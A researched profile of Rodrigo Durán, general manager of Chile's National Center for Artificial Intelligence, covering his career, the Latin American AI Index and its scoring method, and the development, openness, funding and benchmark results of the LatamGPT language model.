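# Rodrigo Durán, General Manager of Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA)

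## Education, government work and the route to CENIA

Rodrigo Durán Rojas is the general manager of Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA), a non-profit research center funded mainly with public money. He trained in economics and public policy and worked in government before joining the center. He is known outside Chile through two CENIA projects, the Latin American AI index (ILIA), which scores countries on their readiness for AI, and LatamGPT, an open language model for the region. He is ILIA's executive director.

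Journalists in Chile also turn to him when AI is in the news. In September 2026, he appeared on the streaming program of the daily La Tercera, which published two articles from the conversation, *Rodrigo Durán, gerente general del Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Silva, 2026) and, a day later, *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia* (Ferraro, 2026). He had appeared on Radio Infinita in June (*Gerente General CENIA*, 2026). He also writes opinion columns.

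CENIA actively seeks some of this coverage, and Durán usually appears in the press as its representative. By 2023 the center had a communications department, a press agency and a workshop that trained its people as spokespersons, and it counted 211 media appearances from January of that year, about 26 a month, according to CENIA's *Memoria Año 2023 Gestión de Investigación, Administración y Asuntos Económicos* (2024). The AI section of the public broadcaster TVN, which carries some of his columns, lists CENIA as its editorial partner.

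### Manager and director

The press and CENIA itself use several titles for the same job. In Spanish, Durán is *gerente* (manager) or *gerente general* (general manager). An older English version of CENIA's *Training and Education* page has "CEO" under his name and "Manager" in the text beside it. TVN combined the two as "Gerente / Director ejecutivo" above his July 2026 column, *Un esquema que ofrezca certeza jurídica al minimizar el riesgo de judicialización*.

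The confusion over Durán's title goes back at least to CENIA's *Memoria Año 2022 Gestión de Investigación, Administrativa y Asuntos Económicos* (2023), which says the heads of technology transfer meet every week with "the executive director and the director". The same report lists only a manager and a director, so the executive director was presumably the manager. Durán is also an executive director at ILIA, which adds to the confusion.

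Durán's post is separate from that of CENIA's director, who is a scientist. Álvaro Soto, a computer science professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, was director from the center's first year and still held the post on 24 December 2025, the date of TVN's *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA* (2025). Pablo Barceló had succeeded him by the end of October 2026. CENIA's annual reports list Barceló as a principal investigator in its work on combining neural networks with logic. According to *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia* (Zecchetto, 2026), he wants a studio for building startups, a new version of LatamGPT and a network of regional centers that would share AI capacity. The date of the handover and the reason for it remain unclear.

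CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025) describes the director, Soto, and his deputy, Marcela Peña, as leading the center's strategy and science. The director also sits on the board, with one representative from each of the four founding universities, one from industry and one from the principal investigators. The general manager has no seat. Soto also appeared as legal representative on the 2023 accounts.

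The general manager's job has changed since 2022, when CENIA defined it as coordinating the center's general operation so that it met its development plan. Durán's biography on CENIA's current *Training and Education* page lists him as responsible for technology transfer and institutional relations. His statements about companies, ministries and partner institutions describe his own work, so they carry more weight than his statements about the science behind language models, which is done by others. Soto and the researcher Carlos Aspillaga, for example, led the center's first GPT project, in which they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on biology papers.

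### The center he manages

Chile's science ministry published the country's first national AI policy in October 2021. Its three parts cover the conditions for AI (talent, infrastructure and data), its development and adoption, and its ethics, regulation and social effects. CENIA began its first year the following month. It trains people, does research and tries to get the results into use, which closely fits the first two parts of the policy. When the government later presented its bill to regulate AI, it cited CENIA's creation as one of the country's advances. Soto was among the experts who worked on the 2024 update of the policy.

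The Universidad Católica, the Universidad de Chile, the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez founded the center. ANID, the state research agency, granted it US$10.1 million of the US$11.2 million it had requested. ANID made its largest cuts to researchers' incentive payments and air travel. It raised the budget line for professional staff, which covers engineers, the executive team and outreach staff, so those cuts spared the part of the center where Durán worked. The peso later fell, and at the exchange rate CENIA used in its 2022 report, the grant was worth US$7.6 million.

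CENIA started slowly, with three people handling administration and the Universidad Católica as temporary host. Hiring and spending had to follow the university's rules, and staff could have only temporary contracts, which made it hard to recruit people with permanent jobs elsewhere. Between August 2022 and July 2023 CENIA became an independent non-profit corporation with its own employees, which it says helps set it apart from other Chilean research centers. CENIA attributes a sixfold rise in technology transfer projects over the first year to a reorganized transfer unit and to the new legal form, which let it negotiate price, scope and intellectual property itself. An independent corporation also needs more management than a project inside a university.

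CENIA's accounts for 2023 show costs of about 2.2 billion pesos (roughly US$2.6 million), almost three-quarters of it for wages and fees. The center sold services for 491 million pesos and closed the year with a deficit of 338 million. Income from companies and public tenders grew from 2% of the total in its first year to more than 22% in its second, against a target of 20%. In the third year, technology transfer brought in US$644,000. CENIA describes that sum as 27% of its total income in one passage and 27% of its base funding in another, but in either case the state still paid for most of the center.

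CENIA had 50 professionals, 37 of them men, and 84 students, according to a June 2022 count. An undated profile of the center, in a series on Chile's *centros basales* (research centers with base funding from the state), puts the staff at more than 150 professionals. Some of the growth may come from a different definition of staff, since many of the center's researchers hold their main contracts at universities.

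The research falls into five lines:

- deep learning for vision and language
- neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to logical reasoning
- AI that borrows from neuroscience
- machine learning for physical systems
- human-centered AI, which covers fairness, transparency and social effects

CENIA published 65 indexed papers in its second year, when it had expected 40, and 94 in its third, when the goal was 44.

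Technology transfer means paid work for companies and public bodies. Engineers built the fuel company Copec a system that finds faults in mining vehicles from thermal images. Other teams worked on checking medical bills automatically and on farming for the agriculture ministry's planning office. By its third year CENIA had 15 contracts with industry and 21 projects with companies. The remaining task, outreach, includes school workshops, public seminars, the index and advice on legislation. Outreach also brought in US$155,000 in the second year and more than US$300,000 in the third.

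### Education and career

Durán has an *ingeniero comercial* degree and a master's degree in economics and public policy, both from the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. An *ingeniero comercial* has studied business and economics, not engineering in the usual sense, so the title misleads people outside Chile. Ferraro's article, which calls him "the engineer", can mislead them further. None of his published biographies mentions training in computer science.

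Before joining CENIA, Durán was chief of staff to Carolina Torrealba, Chile's first undersecretary of science. His online biographies from CENIA, the Inter-American Development Bank and the Frankfurt Book Fair all include this post but give no dates for it. He must have held it between the science ministry's first months and mid-2022, by which time he was at CENIA. The biographies list no earlier jobs.

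A 2018 law created the ministry to bring science and technology policy together in one institution. Torrealba ranked second there, after the minister, Andrés Couve. The ministry's main work on AI in those years was the national policy, which it drew up with a committee of experts and a public consultation. A chief of staff in such an office would have been close to that work, but Durán's biographies do not say whether he took part in it, and his later interest in AI policy does not show that he did.

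At CENIA he first ran outreach (*vinculación* or *divulgación*, depending on the document). The unit began work in March 2022 with two full-time employees and an outside adviser. CENIA names Durán as its head in the report on that year, when Rolando Martínez was manager. CENIA describes the unit's difficulties in the report's list of lessons learned. Researchers had little time and spent it on papers and company projects, because their universities measured those. Leaders in government and business confused basic concepts. Teenagers knew more about AI than adults did, and the unit decided to write everything so that a teenager could follow it. Ministries, international bodies and schools sent requests faster than the staff could answer them.

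The 2023 report still listed Durán as head of outreach. That year the unit and its partners held 85 activities for about 26,900 people. The unit had stopped waiting for researchers to volunteer and recruited students instead, and it looked for other institutions to share the logistics of events. CENIA concluded that it had to take a more active part in debates on regulation, because AI was moving faster than lawmakers' knowledge of it. The index and Durán's seats on policy bodies are part of this work, and he took on both while he led outreach or soon afterwards.

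Meanwhile, Martínez had moved to technology transfer, and a new unit under Elisa Palma had taken over the organization of the center. The 2023 report lists both as heads, under Soto and Peña, and mentions no manager in its account of the structure. Durán was promoted to general manager between that report and 23 June 2026, when Radio Infinita interviewed him in that role. The Frankfurter Buchmesse biography calls him manager but is undated, and the text of the 2024 report's chapter on structure names no manager, so neither narrows the date.

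Durán's duties now cover both his former unit and the one Martínez ran in 2023. This makes his job closer to that of a chief representative to companies and governments than to the 2022 manager's post, which emphasized general operations.

Durán's biographies list his posts but do not state who recruited him to CENIA, whether he competed for the manager's job, or why the center chose him. Nothing in them shows that his ministry post led to his outreach work, or that the outreach work led to his management job.

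He has kept the job through the change of director. On 3 November 2026, four days after the report on Barceló's plans, the business daily Diario Financiero published his column *La región ya tiene planes de inteligencia artificial, ahora necesita recursos*, identifying him as both executive director of ILIA and *gerente* of CENIA.

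## The Latin American AI index and his part in regional policy

ILIA scores countries on a scale from 0 to 100. CENIA and ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for the region, have published the index every year since 2023, and Durán has often explained it. He presented the first edition at TICAL 2023, an academic computing conference. At the launch of the third edition in Santiago on 3 October 2025, he presented the findings as "Director ILIA", according to the event program, ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index 2025* (2025).

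The European Union paid for the 2025 edition through Global Gateway, its foreign investment program, according to Soto, Durán and colleagues in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (2026). They also credit Google and Amazon Web Services with an essential part in keeping the index going, and thank two development banks and ANID, which funds CENIA. Google and Amazon sell cloud computing, which counts in a country's favor in the index, and the report includes a case study of each company's technology, but this doesn't show that either company influenced a score. Durán was one of seven people who coordinated the edition, four from CENIA and three from ECLAC. The core team was a technical coordinator, a data analyst and a research assistant.

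### From raw figures to a score

The index has three dimensions. Enabling factors (40% of the total) are infrastructure, data and human talent. Research, development and adoption (35%) covers scientific papers, startups and software, and the use of AI by people, industry and government. Governance (25%) covers national strategies, membership of international bodies, and regulation.

Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, set out the calculation. It starts from a raw figure, such as the number of GPUs (the chips that train AI models) in a country's supercomputers. The team often divides this by population, then places each country between the lowest and the highest in the group:

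score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The scale is reversed for measures where less is better, such as the price of broadband. Each indicator is the simple average of its sub-indicators, and the total combines the indicators using fixed weights. A score of 100 means the best in the region, which may still be poor by world standards.

Chile's infrastructure score for 2025 shows how the weights work. Chile had 82.10 for connectivity, which counts for half, and 37.21 for computing and 53.84 for devices, which count for a quarter each. That gives 63.81. The same procedure yields the other components and then the total:

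| Dimension | Components and their weights | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | Infrastructure 63.81 (45%), data 65.77 (25%), talent 66.75 (30%) | 65.18 | 40% | 26.07 |
| Research, development and adoption | Research 82.18 (40%), innovation and development 50.15 (30%), adoption 65.79 (30%) | 67.65 | 35% | 23.68 |
| Governance | Vision and institutions 94.44 (50%), international 62.50 (20%), regulation 78.39 (30%) | 83.24 | 25% | 20.81 |
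| Total | | | | 70.56 |

Computing power accounts for only 4.5% of the total score (a quarter of 45% of 40%). Vision and institutions accounts for 12.5% and covers having a strategy, involving the public in it and putting someone in charge. A government can therefore raise its score more by improving these than by adding computing power.

Some countries lack data for some measures. The team fills most gaps with regressions on related measures, and others by copying the value of the country with the closest GDP per head. The second method can produce a poor match. Its table lists Venezuela's GDP per head as US$15,944, higher than Argentina's or Mexico's, which makes Costa Rica the closest match. That figure is hard to reconcile with the fall in real incomes that the same document describes for Venezuela.

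Countries above 60 points are "pioneers", those from 35 to 60 "adopters" and those below 35 "explorers".

### Four editions

The first edition drew on teams in 12 countries. *Indice Latinoamericano de IA* (Durán Rojas, 2023), a set of slides, describes the aim as an index that took account of the region's material, social and cultural context. The edition also covered how people discussed AI on social networks and what experts expected, neither of which is part of the three dimensions that now make up the score.

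The 2024 edition covered more countries and began to track adoption. The 2025 edition covered 19 countries and added 28 sub-indicators, with more weight on adoption and talent. Soto described the yearly reports as a move "from a snapshot to a film", according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. Chile's score went from a corrected 70.19 in 2024 to 70.56 in 2025, but Soto and colleagues warn that the two scores are not directly comparable because the measures changed.

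CENIA and ECLAC presented the fourth edition of the index on 20 October 2026. It uses 126 sub-indicators and covers 20 countries, including Trinidad and Tobago for the first time. Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* gives most of the ranking. Chile leads with 71.4, followed by Brazil (68.4) and Uruguay (67.0). Colombia is next with 56.8, about ten points behind Uruguay, followed by Costa Rica (56.0) and Argentina (55.6). Seven countries are still classed as explorers.

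For the first time, the index also compares the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore, which makes up for some of the weakness of a relative scale. These countries have on average about 29 times as many GPUs per million inhabitants as the region. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* that Chile also trails them in infrastructure, research and adoption.

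### Computing, talent and investment

Durán's 2023 slides are the clearest record of his own view of the results. Several are titled "Chile: Un liderazgo frágil" (a fragile leadership). The last one lists four urgent tasks: sovereign computing for public problems, incentives for scientific collaboration across the region, training from secondary school to mid-career retraining, and wider access to the technology. His later statements on the findings are mostly joint, especially the preface to the 2025 edition, which he signed with Soto.

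The case for public computing has become easier to make since then. Brazil has 87.7% of the region's GPUs and 92% of its processing capacity in the 2026 edition. Those shares overstate what Brazilian researchers can use, because much of the capacity in the 2025 data belongs to the oil company Petrobras. One Petrobras machine, Pégaso, had 2,137 high-end Nvidia chips and about 111 times the GPU capacity of Leftraru, the only Chilean machine on the list with GPUs. Chile ranked fourth for computing in 2025 because of its cloud services and secure servers, although its GPU numbers were below the regional average. It can rent computing but has little of its own, a weakness that "sovereign computing" would address.

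Soto and Durán wrote in the preface that the region's talent gap with the world average had widened since 2022 and that the region was losing skilled people faster. They called for "a model that shares talent rather than competes for it". The regional average in 2025 was lowest for advanced talent, at 13.3, compared with 30.3 for professional training and 60.6 for basic AI literacy.

The region has made some progress since. In 2025, 6 of the 19 countries taught early AI skills at school and 8 had a doctoral program in AI. A year later, 11 of the 20 had AI in the curriculum and 14 had doctorates, according to TeleSemana (2026). Argentina was losing AI professionals in 2022 but had a neutral balance by 2025. New programs take years to produce graduates, though, so these changes are still a poor guide to the number of specialists.

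In the preface, Soto and Durán were bluntest about money, writing that governments' enthusiasm had not led to "decisive actions or investments", with Brazil and Costa Rica as partial exceptions. The region has 6.6% of the world's GDP but receives 1.12% of its AI investment, about a sixth of what its share of GDP would suggest. In the same volume, ECLAC's executive secretary, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, cites a milder estimate, that the region invests a quarter of what would be expected. Soto and Durán were more hopeful about data centers, citing nearly US$200 million of public investment and more than US$8 billion of announced private investment for the next decade. However, announcements are a weak measure of investment, and a private data center does not by itself give a country computing capacity it controls.

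The 2026 edition sharpens this criticism. About 85% of the countries have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have budgets for theirs. Colombia's budget is about US$116 million for 106 planned actions. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) also led with the finding about budgets. Press accounts of the launch quoted Soto and Pablo Barceló, not Durán, but two weeks later he published a column in Diario Financiero whose title translates as "The region already has artificial intelligence plans, now it needs resources".

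The index is in tension with Durán's argument that governments should spend, because under its 2025 weights a country can score high with an unfunded strategy. Chile, for example, leads the 2026 ranking but is not one of the two countries that have funded their plans.

Durán sees the index as a common base of information for countries, according to eTrade for all. It can serve that purpose even if the ranking is debatable, because officials can look up a single weakness and ignore the total score. One such weakness is low AI use among small firms, 6.8% of which used AI in the region in 2026, compared with 27.6% of large firms.

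### Why does Chile always come first?

CENIA, which is based in Santiago, runs the index, and Chile has led every edition. Readers may reasonably suspect that the compilers have favored their own country, either on purpose or by measuring what Chile happens to do well.

The published method partly addresses this. Anyone can check how the scores are calculated from the indicators, and most of the data come from organizations outside CENIA, such as the World Bank, LinkedIn and GitHub. The results are also not all favorable to Chile. In 2025 it ranked twelfth in industrial adoption, thirteenth in software development and tenth in cybersecurity. Only 18% of its authors on AI papers were women, compared with 24% for the region.

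First place also doesn't depend much on the 40/35/25 split between the dimensions. Chile ranked first in two of them and second in governance, so another country could overtake it only if governance were weighted much more heavily.

The team found that manual work in Excel had produced several errors in the 2024 edition, and it published the corrections. Chile's total fell from 73.07 to 70.19, but the total for Brazil, its closest rival, fell further, from 69.30 to 64.27. The errors had understated Chile's lead, which grew from 3.8 points to 5.9. One error was leaving conference papers out of the research score, and Chile was the only country whose score rose when the team put them back.

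Another correction concerned "unicorns", startups worth more than a billion dollars. Shifted cells in the spreadsheet had caused some countries' totals to be divided by the wrong population. After the fix, Chile went from 4 points to 100 on this measure. But the corrected table gives Uruguay 53 points and Cuba 39, although it lists no unicorns for either and both should have zero under the index's formula. It is unclear whether this affected the countries' total scores.

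Chile had two unicorns and Brazil had 17, yet Chile gets the top score because it has more per head. Scaling by population is a fair way to judge how common such companies are, but it works less well for AI development that depends on absolute size, such as training a large model, where Brazil has a real advantage. A different scaling method could narrow or reverse Chile's lead.

ECLAC's involvement helps, but less than the UN emblem on the cover suggests. Its staff share the coordination, so people from outside CENIA are involved. But ECLAC did not put the 2025 report through formal editorial review, and the report states that its opinions are the authors' alone. An advisory committee of 70 people from 18 countries also helped with data and had ten days in August 2025 to comment on the draft. That was enough time for members to catch a wrong figure for their own country, but probably not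 to challenge the design.

The objection still has force against the index's design. The method document lists the weights without giving reasons for them. Some of the data, including Coursera course enrollments and the inventory of supercomputers, are not public, so outsiders cannot fully rebuild the scores. Countries also score higher for having AI research centers, a measure on which Chile ranks first and which presumably includes CENIA. Nothing here points to manipulation, but CENIA is scoring a field in which it participates. An independent team that reran the index with other weights would do more to settle the objection than ECLAC's name on the index can.

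### The Senate group, the EU-CELAC group and Chile's AI bill

CENIA's biography of Durán lists two policy posts in the past tense. He chaired the talent working group that Chile's Senate convened for a preliminary draft of a framework law on AI. He also co-chaired the AI working group of the EU-CELAC Digital Alliance, through which the European Union cooperates on digital policy with the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States.

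The biography gives no dates, mandate or results for either post. The Senate group's name suggests that it dealt with training and skills, not with which uses of AI the law should restrict. It is unclear what the group recommended, whether any of its recommendations reached a bill, or what the EU-CELAC group produced while he co-chaired it. The posts show that legislators and diplomats wanted him involved, but not that he influenced their decisions.

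The second post overlaps with his work on the index, because the EU financed the 2025 edition under the same alliance. Without dates, it is unclear whether he was co-chair when the funding was agreed.

Chile's framework law was still a bill when the 2025 index gave the country 50 points out of 100 for AI regulation. It is unclear how far the bill had advanced by late 2026 or what Durán thinks of it. His closest statement is in the 2025 preface, where he and Soto complained that the region often gives priority to "regulatory debates that may inadvertently hinder technological development". The title of his July 2026 column for TVN calls for a scheme that offers legal certainty by reducing the risk of lawsuits. The 2026 index makes a similar argument for clearer rules on text and data mining, the automated copying of texts to train models. Most countries in the region have no specific rules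 for it, which exposes developers to lawsuits and makes local models such as LatamGPT more expensive to train.

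## LatamGPT: his case for a regional model and what was delivered

CENIA coordinates LatamGPT with universities, libraries and public bodies across the region. Work on the model began in January 2023, according to a news story by Cambero. The public could download it from June 2026, about a year later than Durán had announced. CENIA made it by further training a model from the American company Meta. In early tests, LatamGPT did slightly better than Meta's own version of that model on Latin American culture and worse on most other tasks.

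### Durán's argument

Durán makes his case for a regional model most fully in an undated interview with the Argentine business daily El Cronista. The interview mentions a launch planned for June 2025, so it was published before then. El Cronista already calls him manager and executive director of CENIA, so his promotion also came before that date.

American companies made most of the large models, and Durán argues that models from the global North contain too little of Latin America's data and therefore too little of its culture. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) cites the project's promoters, who estimate that Spanish makes up about 4% of the data behind large models and Portuguese about 2%. Rivero's *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (2026) gives 2–3% for the two languages. These figures include text from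 Spain and Portugal, so Latin America's own share is smaller.

Florez (2026), who heads the model's pre-training team, explains in the slides *Latam GPT* why a small share matters. In any large collection of text, a few words make up most of the total and the rest are rare. Latin American names, places and dialect terms are among the rare words in general web collections, and a model learns little from words that seldom appear.

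Durán concludes that the models make more mistakes about Latin America. He repeated this in an interview at the Web Summit in Rio, which Bove (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, reported for the Argentine daily La Nación that July. Good evidence supports it. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, used Wikipedia articles to generate more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the culture of 20 Latin American countries, and made a similar set for Spain. Every model they tested scored higher on Spain. In Spanish, the gap ranged from about 2 points for Mistral's large model to about 10 for Qwen2.5-14B, a small Chinese model. However, two of the nine authors are affiliated with CENIA, and the questions about Spain may have been easier. The gap also tended to be smaller for models that did well overall,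 so general progress may close part of it without a regional model.

More Latin American training text would also do little to fix one source of error, which is the choice of pages a system retrieves. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models that look things up online drew on less local and less diverse news than search engines did.

The case for LatamGPT also includes a political argument that a region that builds no AI has little say in how AI is governed. "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu," Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, said around the launch, in a news report carried by SpaceDaily. The science minister, Aldo Valle, said the region could not be just "a passive user or recipient" of AI. This argument is weaker than the first, because owning a model does not give a country a vote anywhere. But building one does give the country engineers who can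 check what foreign companies tell its regulators, which is probably the better reason to do it.

Durán's aim is fairly modest. He told El Cronista that the project would develop local capabilities and was not trying to compete with the technology giants of the North. LatamGPT would be a foundation model on which others could build applications, and anyone would be free to study, use, copy and change it. *Inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, a later set of slides (Durán Rojas, 2025), also presents it as an open model "from and for" the region. By this standard, LatamGPT doesn't have to beat ChatGPT, but it should be more accurate about the region than the free models that anyone can already download.

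### Building on Llama

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and the software changes the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely, repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers who train a model from scratch start with random parameters, but CENIA started with those of Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

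CENIA then adapted Llama in two stages, according to a copy of the model card (the document that describes a released model) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It first continued pre-training, repeating the same prediction exercise on 297 billion tokens of new text. Florez divides this into about 240 billion tokens of general material, followed by 60 billion of higher-quality text and questions with answers. CENIA then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses, to make it usable as an assistant.

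Some of the new text had never been online. El Cronista mentions court rulings, transcripts of parliamentary debates and documents on human rights violations in Uruguay. Florez's slides also list synthetic (computer-generated) text. It is unclear how much of the total came from institutions in the region.

The model card lists data from 20 countries and territories, but none from Haiti or the English-speaking Caribbean. According to the card, performance is limited outside Spanish, Portuguese and English, so the model is not yet strong in the Indigenous languages that the project's supporters often mention. Cambero reports that the project had built a separate translator for Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island.

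The reason for borrowing Meta's model was cost. Florez uses a standard rule of thumb for the computation that training needs:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With 70 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 1.26 × 10²³ operations. Florez estimates that the training would take six days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips and cost US$360,000. Training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take 39 days and cost US$1.2 million. The six days look optimistic, since each chip would have to run at about twice its rated speed for ordinary 16-bit training. The comparison still holds, but it understates the saving from not starting from scratch, because matching the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama would have taken about 50 times the computation CENIA planned for.

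### What was announced and what came out

| | Durán's announcement | The released model |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2025 | Launch on 10 February 2026, download from 1 June 2026 |
| Parameters | 55 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text | "300 billones" of tokens, 12 terabytes | 297 billion tokens |
| Institutions | More than 30 | More than 75 |
| Access | Anyone can study, use, copy and change it | Anyone can download it, on Meta's license terms |

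In Spanish, "300 billones" means 300 trillion, which is a thousand times the figure for the released model and 20 times what Meta used for Llama. Either Durán or the newspaper almost certainly confused "billones" with the English "billion". Twelve terabytes could not hold 300 trillion tokens, because each would have about a twenty-fifth of a byte. The same sentence also conflates parameters and tokens.

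The model's size did change. In November 2025, Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* still gave it as around 50 billion parameters. Meta does not offer Llama 3.1 in that size, so either the design changed late or the earlier figures were for a different plan.

Boric presented LatamGPT on 10 February 2026, but nobody outside the project could download it yet. Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* gave September as the date for the first version. A briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership, *Launch of the first open large language model for Latin America*, still listed the license and the availability of the weights (the parameter values) as open questions. *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026), from the hosting company Featherless, dates the model's publication to 29 May, and the team announced it on 1 June. CENIA therefore released the model a year after Durán's date,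 though three months before the September date reported in February.

Whether LatamGPT is as open as Durán promised depends on the meaning of "open". *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026), on the European Commission's portal, uses the term "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate for now. The model card permits research and commercial use under the Llama 3.1 Community License, and it advises developers to review Meta's terms before they change the model or pass it on. According to the card, the training data, a data catalog and a technical report would also be released "soon", but no technical report seems to have appeared since.

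The project's description on Hugging Face, *LATAM GPT*, calls the model "built entirely in the region". That may be fair for the data collection and later training, but the parameters CENIA started with were not built in the region.

LatamGPT has few known uses. Brookings reported in November 2025 that several Chilean municipalities were testing it to reduce school dropout and improve health services. Those trials came before the public release, and their results are unclear. In July 2026, the project's Hugging Face page, *LatamGPT*, showed 891 downloads of the main model and a bug report about the word "assistant" repeating in a loop. The count excludes people who use the model through hosting companies. Many probably would, because the weights alone take about 140 gigabytes of memory, and a municipality would need several expensive chips to run the model itself.

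### Test results

CENIA released the model without test scores. Vladimir Araujo, a researcher who once co-wrote a paper with Soto, published an early independent evaluation, *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, on the blog vgaraujov. He compared LatamGPT with Meta's own assistant built from the same base model, and with two newer models less than half its size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. All the tests were in Spanish, and higher scores are better.

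| Test | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional culture) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge and reasoning) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
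| HeadQA (medical exams) | 51.2 | 50.4 | invalid | 52.0 |

CENIA's best result is on CHOCLO, a benchmark of 104,847 questions on subjects such as food, wildlife and public figures. Another language model judges whether each answer matches the reference. With so many questions, the 1.9-point lead over Llama is very unlikely to be chance, but it is a small gain from 297 billion tokens of new text. CENIA built both the benchmark and the training data. Any overlap between them would inflate the model's score, and outsiders can't check for it until the data are public.

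The Trueque results are less favorable to LatamGPT. CENIA drew the benchmark's questions from six months of chats with Latin American users, and people reviewed them, so they are probably closer to what users want to know. The version Araujo used has only 500 questions, so LatamGPT's 2.6-point lead over Llama could easily be chance, but Gemma's lead of almost 13 points over LatamGPT is too large to be easily explained by chance. LatamGPT is therefore not clearly better than the best free alternative at answering questions about the region.

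The losses elsewhere are larger than the gains. Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. He treats this as the cause in a companion post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, but calls it a hypothesis in the first post, since CENIA had not released the version from between the two training stages. Florez's slides provide some of the missing evidence, showing that accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 73% to 63% during continued pre-training. The team tried to limit the damage by mixing science and mathematics text back in and by making smaller adjustments at each step. It is unclear whether the drop comes from the final run or an earlier trial.

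Brookings quotes CENIA's general manager as saying that it would "likely take at least a decade" to represent the region's full diversity. It does not name the manager, but Durán held the post by then.

### Money and computing

The initial budget was tiny for a project of this kind. CENIA put in about US$300,000 and CAF, the development bank for Latin America and the Caribbean, committed US$250,000, according to Rivero. Continued pre-training alone would use almost two-thirds of that total at the cost Florez estimated. The total excludes the data and staff time that partner institutions gave, so the real cost was higher.

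The University of Tarapacá, in the northern Chilean city of Arica, provides the regional part of the computing. El Cronista and Rivero put its investment at US$10 million, while IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* puts the supercomputer at US$4.5 million. The higher figure may cover the whole computing center. IntelliNews also reports that the model was first trained on Amazon's cloud and that the Tarapacá machine is for later versions. Amazon Web Services, also a funder of the AI index, was among the organizations that presented the model in February.

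Microsoft joined in October 2026, when it signed a two-year memorandum with CENIA and offered US$250,000 in Azure cloud credits, which CENIA must use by February 2027. TeleSemana notes that this is computing capacity, not cash, and that LatamGPT already ran on Azure. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab will help write the technical plan, and the two sides plan case studies in education, health and public services. The credits equal CAF's whole contribution, so they matter to CENIA, but they also tie the model's daily operation more closely to an American company.

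### Which kind of sovereignty?

Critics object to this dependence because the project's supporters talk so much about technological sovereignty. Brookings points out that an adapted model inherits the assumptions of its base, including its cultural biases and the way it splits words into tokens. Switzerland, by contrast, trained a public model from scratch, with sustained state funding and central coordination. CENIA's answer is practical, summarized in Florez's slides as "Reuse, do not re-train". That was the right choice, because a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on what CENIA could afford would almost certainly have been worse than Llama.

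Rivero objects on commercial grounds that a large company can adapt its own model to Latin America at little cost, so any advantage may be short-lived. Soto's reply, which Rivero quotes from Wired, is that the region "cannot sit around waiting" for foreign companies to ask what it needs. His example is a teaching tool that would probably illustrate a lesson with George Washington. That is a reason for Latin Americans to do the work, but not for them to build a separate model. Gemma's Trueque score suggests that general models are already improving on regional questions. Karmim and colleagues also tested PatagonIA, a model specialized in Chilean Spanish. It scored 82.0% on Latin American questions in Spanish, below the 83.9% of Mistral's medium-sized general model.

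Araujo asks whether the region should train models at all or concentrate on collecting data that any model can use. The data and the tests will stay useful after newer models overtake LatamGPT, and developers could feed the same material to a stronger model when it answers a question. Concentrating on data is the better plan on cost. CENIA's best counterargument is about skills. Soto compares Latin American researchers without a large model of their own to people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. Rivero, who is skeptical about the market, largely agrees that the project can deliver real value through training people and through its research networks.

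Money and politics may be the harder problem. Rivero recalls the fiber-optic network that the South American bloc UNASUR announced in 2009 to reduce the region's dependence on internet routes through the United States. Governments never built it, and UNASUR later collapsed. LatamGPT has got further, with a working model and partners in 15 countries, but it needs regular updates, and one-off grants and credits are a poor way to pay for them.

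LatamGPT supports sovereignty in the sense closest to Durán's stated aim, local capability. The region now has people who have trained a large model, a body of text that its own institutions chose, and tests for checking foreign systems. Anyone with enough chips can also run the model without permission from a cloud company. But the region still depends on foreign suppliers. Meta provided the base model, American companies provide the chips and most of the known cloud computing, and an improved version will probably need another foreign base model. Florez's own slides use a stricter standard for sovereignty, which is who decides "what gets priced out, what gets deprecated". Part of the answer for LatamGPT will come in February 2027, when the Microsoft credits expire and CENIA has to pay for the cloud itself, find another sponsor or move the model to Arica.

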